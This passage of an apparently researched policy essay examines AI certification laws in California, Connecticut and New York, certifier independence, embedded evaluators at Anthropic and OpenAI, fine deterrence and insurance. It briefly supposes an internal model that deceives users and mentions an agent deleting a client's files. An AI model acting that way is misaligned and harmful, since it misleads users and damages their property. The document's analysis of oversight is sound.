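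California's SB 813 began as a bill about occupational therapists' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Amendments in March 2025 replaced its text with a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would designate private certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Their certificates would be a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

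The plan gave certifiers a lot of freedom. They would audit their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could accept or reject their plans but not modify them. The organisation sponsoring the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the near-total immunity, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken it. Under the amended version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the victim could rebut this with evidence.

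Later amendments also removed the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. By June 2026 the bill directed the commission to write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the minimum required by state law, and IVOs would check whether it went substantially further. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. In July an Assembly committee added a clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a legal claim that an AI system caused harm. The bill that passed on 30 August no longer included the commission or its two sets of standards.

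The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs. It must publish the qualifying criteria, including expertise and independence, by January 2028. As in Connecticut, applicants propose their own tests and metrics, but the law does not cap the number of IVOs.

The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other failures. Unlike Connecticut's Act, the law does not list harm caused by a certified model, though such harm might be evidence that the IVO was incompetent.

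The signed version of SB 813 supervises the certifiers but gives their certificates very little legal force. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the agency must publish a notice that the state is not endorsing any AI system. The bill's first version gave certificates great legal force with barely any supervision of the certifiers. The signed law could become more important if a future California law required audits and used the IVOs that the state has already vetted.

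### The dispute over safe harbours

Supporters of SB 813's original shield thought it would draw companies into a scheme they could otherwise ignore. A group of academics and civil-society experts wrote that the bill would give AI companies an incentive to follow state-of-the-art requirements for finding and reducing risks, and that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt the technology. A legal shield also costs the state little, since it requires no subsidies and few inspectors.

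The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, replied that companies didn't need the shield. A company that follows meaningful safety standards can already tell the court that it did, and the court can decide whether the company was careful enough. In their view, the shield would matter most when the certifier's standards were inadequate, and victims would then lose their claims because of the certifier's poor work.

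Committee staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the original bill would have prevented the family from holding either the company or the software's developer liable. The bill would also have given companies a reason not to look for problems, because what they found might be used as evidence of intentional misconduct.

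This dispute depends partly on how much safer certification makes products. For example, if a liability shield led more companies to join, injuries might fall from 100 a year to 80. Twenty people would escape injury, but the other 80 might get no compensation, whereas all 100 could have sued before. Some legislators might accept that trade if injuries fell to 10. Nobody yet has such figures for AI, and the cheaper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would miss deliberate concealment, so there is little reason to assume a large fall.

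The four versions of legal protection in California and Connecticut differ greatly in strength.

| Measure | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defeats a claim for injury or property damage, whoever the defendant is | Does not cover intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as amended in April 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took due care | Victim can overcome it with evidence; covers developers only |
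| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Court can consider it in a private claim for injury or property damage | Must concern a harm within the certificate's approved scope; no use against the state |
| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | Audit must follow a standard identified under the law |

The April 2025 presumption would probably have changed less than its name implies. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption would have made that harder only if courts demanded stronger evidence than usual.

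Connecticut's benefit is weaker still, because the Act creates no presumption and leaves the court to weigh the certificate with the other evidence. A certificate covering privacy would not help in a case about a physical injury. A company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled its IVO, or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The last condition is a good one because it gives companies a reason to fix problems after they are certified. Unlike California's final law, the Act also keeps certificates out of cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, so a lenient IVO can't weaken the state's own enforcement.

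Such a small benefit may not attract any companies. If the Consumer Attorneys are right that courts already take this kind of evidence into account, a company gains little by paying an IVO for it. Connecticut's evaluators may consider how many companies took part, and their report should give some early evidence on whether companies will join without real protection from liability.

Compulsory certification would avoid much of this dispute, because a government that requires certification doesn't have to reward companies for it with protection from their victims' lawsuits. A coalition of consumer and children's groups made this argument against SB 813, saying the best option was to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm.

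### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies and President Trump signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

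A company that misses these deadlines faces no legal penalty. It would break a public promise to the president, and the embarrassment may be enough to make most companies comply on time. Embarrassment is less likely to ensure a good audit, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor but not how thorough the audit was.

Six companies are also a very small market. Connecticut will approve at most five certifiers, and if five shared the companies equally, most would have only one frontier client. Such a certifier could lose most of its income by failing that client's model.

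## Keeping certifiers independent of the companies they assess

A company that chooses and pays its own certifier can switch to another if it fails the assessment. The certifier therefore gains by passing it, and the people a bad product might hurt have no say in the contract. This can distort an assessment even without a bribe, because many results are borderline and the assessor who judges them knows that a pass will keep the client.

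### When reputation is enough

Defenders of the arrangement reply that a certifier has only its credibility to sell. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit-rating agencies, summarises the argument as it applies to them: they depend so much on investors' trust that no single fee could be worth risking it.

Fear of losing its reputation is more likely to keep a certifier honest if it has many clients. If a certifier with 100 equal clients passes one that should fail, it risks 99% of its income to keep 1%. A certifier with only two could lose half its income by failing one. Reputation also works only if wrongly issued certificates are discovered fairly soon and whoever chooses the certifier wants an accurate answer. Retailers that require a UL mark want accuracy because they don't want to sell appliances that catch fire. A company that needs a certificate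 only because the law requires it may prefer a certifier known for leniency.

Even a large auditor with a good reputation can fail to stay independent of a client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. Enron's false accounts came to light in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. The risk of losing its reputation had not been enough to keep the firm independent.

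Congress responded by severely restricting the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judges that this has worked so far, but is less positive about rating agencies, which still sell other services. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from analytics. An AI certifier that also sold consulting or security software to developers would have a second reason to please them.

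### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. In a trial run with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the auditors' terms at 233 randomly chosen plants and left another 240 under the old rules (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

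Under those old rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

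The trial changed four things. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, nearly twice the 24,000 that plants under the old rules reported paying on average. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

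The researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than much lower ones. The new terms cut false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest people.

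Average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most harshly. Honest audits probably would have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

The trial made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated their readings, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The trial does show that rotation and the threat of losing certification were not enough on their own, since Gujarat already had both.

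The money came from research funds, so the trial didn't show whether plants would have tolerated a levy. Pollution is also easier to measure than most of what an AI certifier looks at. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument. The nearest equivalent for AI is a fixed test, such as ranking paired CVs, which a second certifier could repeat on a stored copy of the model. A second certifier would find it much harder to check whether a company's managers took a warning seriously.

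### Car testers and bond raters

American garages that test car emissions have a similar problem. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers whose cars fail can more easily try another garage when there are many to choose from.

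Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so some of the difference might reflect other features of busy areas. But garages lost customers whose vehicles they failed, which suggests that they did compete on leniency. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition encourages leniency especially when sellers can't compete freely on price. This casts doubt on Hadfield and Clark's expectation that licensed certifiers will compete only on cost and efficiency. It also suggests a risk in adopting only half of the Gujarat reform. If a government fixed certifiers' fees but let companies keep choosing among certifiers, it would remove one of the harmless ways to compete and could push certifiers towards leniency.

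Bond ratings show what can happen when the payer changes. Investors used to buy ratings from the agencies. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P, but they rose and the gap closed after it began charging issuers. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

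*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports a more favourable view of the same change. It finds that once issuers paid, the agencies predicted defaults more accurately and sooner than agencies paid by investors, so the higher ratings may have reflected better information. Better information might explain a change in the ratings of weak companies, about which outsiders know least, but it explains the link between ratings and expected fees less well. Fees and better information could both have affected ratings, so a certifier paid by the developer might learn more and still be too generous.

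Making customers pay for certification would not remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that raters' judgements were likely to favour the paying investor's interests, although scrutiny by well-informed investors reduced this bias. A hospital that has already built its records system on a model, for example, would not welcome a finding that the model is unsafe.

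### Eight announced visits to PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. Its design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system from 1997. About 300,000 women in 65 countries received the implants.

The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and some of the staff knew about the silicone. Mas later told the police that he had ordered employees to hide the evidence from TÜV Rheinland. There is no good evidence that TÜV Rheinland knew. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During those years they never examined the business records or had the finished implants inspected. Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its sales could have revealed that the company was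 buying far too little of the approved gel.

After French surgeons reported ruptured implants, the national regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013, but PIP had gone bankrupt soon after the inspection, so victims who wanted compensation had to pursue the certifier. In 2017 the EU's top court ruled that the law had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits or check devices and records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent.

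So the PIP case is evidence that a commercial certifier may not pay for checks that the law doesn't require and the client doesn't want. It is only weak evidence that fees corrupt a certifier's judgement. The EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and generally limits a lead auditor to three consecutive years with one manufacturer. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of PIP's invoices would be records of computing use, which an auditor could compare with the training runs the company had declared.

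### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers' engineers to do some of its certification work. The engineers represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A few dozen FAA staff were overseeing a Boeing organisation of about 1,500 people.

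The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result and found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

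In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. Other FAA staff knew that MCAS had changed, but an international review found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted.

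A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US grounding lasted twenty months.

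No independent reviewer with all the test results checked the final version of MCAS. Like the recruitment tool that gained web access in June, MCAS had changed after people formed their view of it. People inside Boeing had the relevant knowledge, which is the main argument for delegation, but they had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's FAA representatives, 39% reported undue pressure.

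Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about critical software, the FAA must approve the individuals who will represent the agency, and supervisors may not pressure or interfere with those individuals. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to replace it. A government that wants to assess frontier models will face the same shortage and will be tempted to let developers' staff do the work.

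### What independence costs

Random assignment prevents a developer from shopping for a lenient certifier. It works best where many certifiers can do the same job. If a country has only three teams able to attack a frontier model, choosing among them at random changes little, and a developer may reasonably object to a team that doesn't understand its systems. Each new certifier also gains access to the developer's trade secrets. Random assignment also weakens the incentive for careful work, because such work no longer brings certifiers more clients. The government would have to supply that incentive, as the Gujarat trial did by paying for accuracy.

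Paying certifiers from a common fund prevents a client from withholding the fee after a bad report. This need not be expensive for frontier AI, since yearly audits of six developers would cost $30 million at an assumed $5 million per company. But somebody must set the fees and divide the levy, and companies will lobby that person. Certifiers may also become slow or careless if they know the fund will renew their contracts whatever they do. A fund is also of limited use while clients still choose their certifiers, because a certifier that fails a client can lose next year's work.

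Re-inspection makes carelessness riskier for certifiers. Suppose a certifier falsifies reports on five products, and each product has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked by a second team. The chance of at least one recheck is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Repeating a few automated tests is cheap, but repeating a months-long audit of a whole company could double the cost. An agency could limit the cost by rechecking only parts of the work, such as one set of tests and the records of one release decision, as long as the certifier couldn't predict which parts.

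Supporters of rotation argue that long relationships make auditors too sympathetic to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. A new team needs time to learn how a company works, and an AI company's next model may arrive just as the team has done so. Rotating only the lead assessor would lose less knowledge, but it would do little to reduce the firm's incentive to keep the client. Gujarat's experience with a three-year limit on audit firms also shows that auditors can compete for new clients by being lenient even when they must leave their current ones.

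Liability gives a certifier a reason to look for problems beyond those its contract requires it to check. People who sued TÜV Rheinland over defective PIP breast implants spent years arguing about whether it owed them anything, so a law that makes certifiers liable has to specify to whom and for what failures. Liability does little to deter a small non-profit with few assets. A large certifier can pay damages, but it may insist on so many exclusions and disclaimers that its certificate means little, or it may refuse to assess frontier models at all.

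The remaining option is a public accreditor that inspects the certifiers. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded by a levy on those companies and on brokers. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many of the audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common the problem is across all audits. Without inspections, though, few outsiders would have known about these failures. An AI accreditor would have to compete with developers for staff who can read a technical audit critically.

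For hiring tools and other common products, a government could assign certifiers at random, pay them from a common fund and re-inspect their work, much as Gujarat did. Random assignment is less useful for frontier developers because there are so few of them. For these companies, it is more promising to combine a common fund with a public accreditor that can see the same evidence as the certifier.

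### Making an insurer pay

A rival proposal is to require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium, and pay the victims if something went wrong, so approving a dangerous developer would cost the insurer money. Insurers did this for steam boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it insured.

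Boiler explosions were frequent enough for insurers to learn which boilers were dangerous. AI has a shorter record, and many insurers have been trying to limit their cover for it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A law requiring cover that no insurer would sell would amount to a ban.

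Insurers' retreat from covering AI may be temporary. They also excluded many cyber losses from general policies, and a separate cyber insurance market developed. A few companies already sell AI cover, including the AI Underwriting Company, which launched the AIUC-1 standard. But insurers rely on their clients' losses being mostly independent, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

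Insurers have too little incentive to prevent losses far larger than their policies cover. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $500 million. The expected yearly loss is $100 million, but the insurer's share is only $500,000. An inspection that cost $2 million and halved the risk would save society $50 million a year in expectation but save the insurer only $250,000. The insurer wouldn't pay for the inspection, and its small expected loss would give it only a modest reason to refuse the client.

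Nuclear power shows one way to increase the financial stake in preventing accidents. In the United States, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, but they are fierce rivals and would have to let one another's inspectors in. The pool would still cover losses only up to a limit, and the developers might not have the money when a claim arrived, which is also a problem with fines.

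Mandatory insurance therefore looks most useful for moderate harms that happen often enough for insurers to price, such as an agent deleting a client's files. It is weakest against rare catastrophes, for which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found the strongest reasons to expect developers to take too little care. Insurers might also keep their inspectors' findings private, so a law would have to make them report serious dangers to the regulator.

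### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team of six from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish findings rather than issue certificates, and no law obliges either company to act on the findings. But each company chose its own evaluators, so they raise much the same question of independence as certifiers do.

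The arrangements do best on payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, only free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff are accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs.

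An evaluator that takes no fee still needs access, and the company decides who gets it. METR would lose no revenue if Anthropic cut off its access, but its work would become less informative and perhaps less attractive to donors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

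Some of the other evaluators have commercial interests. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic, has a joint business group with Anthropic to help large organisations adopt Anthropic's models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

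Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The terms they settled on differ, according to Anthropic, Transluce and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
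|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether the removal was justified | Whether it affected the conclusions | How it affected the conclusions |
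| Other terms | Company cannot veto publication | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | No information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member who takes part. Screening them for security problems and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out critics.

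The ban on publishing results about internal models matters more. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and if it finds that the model deceives users, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. Apollo's rule about conversations has a similar weakness, because an employee might describe a problem that appears in no document, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

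METR has already had to publish an assessment with large gaps. Its staff began the work at Anthropic in August, before the October terms, and the company had the right to remove any non-public information from the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

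METR has used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have had little reason to publish that. However, one disagreement about a warning threshold is a mild test, and it does not show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop selling its best model.

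Transluce's agreement partly solves the confidentiality problem by sending the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, reported to the regulator. If evaluators had to send unredacted reports to a government agency with secure facilities and expert staff, companies could keep trade secrets from their rivals without hiding the evidence from everyone who might act on it.

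## Setting fines high enough to deter

When an audit finds serious violations, the agency needs a penalty large enough that the company would rather comply than pay. The fines in recent US state laws on frontier models are far too small to deter a developer that can save a lot of money by breaking a rule.

### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. People break the law if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else.

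For a company, the calculation goes like this. If it obeys a rule, it earns some profit, π. If it breaks the rule, it gains an extra amount, *G*, but there is a probability, *p*, that the regulator catches it and makes it pay a fine, *F*. Its average profit from breaking the rule is then π + *G* − *pF*. That is no better than obeying if

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

The fine therefore has to be at least *G*/*p*. If the regulator catches every offender, a fine equal to the gain is enough. If it catches one in five, the fine has to be at least five times the gain.

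Suppose a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue can gain $200 million by skipping safety tests and releasing a model early, and the regulator has a 20% chance of catching and fining it. For the expected penalty to match the gain, the fine must be $200 million ÷ 0.2, or $1 billion, which is a fifth of the developer's revenue. Many laws cap fines at a share of revenue. A cap of 3%, which the EU's AI Act uses for general-purpose models, would limit this developer's fine to $150 million and its expected penalty to $30 million. That fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain, because it is less than the $200 million gain. A fixed fine of $1 million would give an expected penalty of $200,000, a thousandth of the gain.

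For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the 3% cap is $1.5 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $300 million, enough to deter the same $200 million gain. But a larger company may also gain more from an early release, because it has more customers. If its gain were also ten times as large, the expected penalty would fall short by the same proportion as before. At this detection rate, a 3% cap deters only violations worth up to 0.6% of yearly revenue, whatever the company's size.

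The condition assumes that a company cares only about its average profit. A smaller fine will deter a company that dislikes risk, while a start-up that must release its model first or go bankrupt may gamble despite a larger fine. Becker shows that gamblers respond more to an increase in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size. Deterrence also depends on the company's own estimate of *p*, so a regulator that catches offenders without publicity will deter few others.

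If offenders are indifferent to risk, Becker's model implies that society should catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those it catches, since investigations cost money and a fine only transfers it. In practice, judges and juries may refuse to impose a penalty that looks disproportionate, and regulators sometimes punish the wrong company. The alternative is to raise *p*, the chance of catching an offender. If yearly audits raised it from 20% to 80% for the developer in the example, the fine needed would fall from $1 billion to $250 million.

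### Fines in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. All three laws require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

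The details below come from the texts of the laws: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for fines | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; developer's revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
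| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
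| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report serious incidents, but these fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fines.

A fine of $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in revenue takes in every eleven minutes, may be enough for some duties. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and writing one costs a company of this size very little. But if a developer hides an incident or quietly ignores its framework, the chance of detection is low and the gain could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

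Fines for several violations could add up. A court would have to find 334 violations to reach $1 billion under the New York or Illinois limits. None of the three laws specifies how to count violations, such as whether a missing incident report is one violation or a new one each day. By contrast, New York and Illinois charge $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to file a statement naming its owners and contacts.

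Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York have no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement. The requirement could deter violations more than the fines do, because audits raise *p*. But the fine for a first failure to get an audit is also at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer might save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine once.

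Fining developers for ignoring their own frameworks has another weakness. The laws list the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

Earlier versions of these laws had larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and RAISE also allowed $10 million in the superseded text in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026). California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost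 $1 billion, the first fine could reach $100 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $20 million, which is a hundred times the expected penalty under SB 53 but only a tenth of the gain in the example.

The legislatures in California and New York defended the smaller fines by saying that their main aim was transparency. A developer that is publicly penalised can also lose customers, and the laws still allow lawsuits against it on other grounds. For a developer whose customers care about safety, those costs could be much larger than the fine.

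### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. For a company with assets of *A*, the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × min(*F*, *A*) ≥ *G*. In the example, a developer with assets of less than $1 billion will skip the tests even if the law allows a fine of $10 billion.

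The largest frontier developers are worth far more than that, but they could also cause far more harm than they could pay for. Much of their value consists of expected future profits, which might vanish after a disaster, when the fine would be due. In the extreme case, Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, there may be few people or companies left to hold responsible after the worst AI catastrophes.

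Regulators can fine unsafe conduct before it causes harm. A fine for skipping a test only has to outweigh what the company gains by skipping it, and the company may easily be able to pay that much even if it could not pay for the possible damage. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) reports a related argument from a panel of legal, insurance and technology specialists, who observed that courts react to harm after it occurs, whereas regulation can reduce the risk in advance. However, the regulator has to know beforehand which conduct is unsafe, and this is often uncertain for frontier models.

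The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using lawsuits over smaller harms to make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe they created. Suppose a model helps a criminal cause $10 million in damage, and a jury finds that the developer's carelessness also created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster was $100 million, so the court would add $100 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster could bankrupt it.

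Trout doubts that this would work. It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and the ratio in this example is ten. Trout adds that accidents which reveal a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find and that juries' estimates of the risk would vary widely, so a developer might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

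Trout would instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risks. To reward honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Developers would take part, but the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. This approach has the advantage of collecting the money before any disaster. But a fee encourages care only if taking more care reduces it. Trout criticises the old fees for US nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power and not on how safely the operator ran it. Trout's own fee would depend on the amount of computing, so it could have the same fault unless the experts also judged each developer's precautions.

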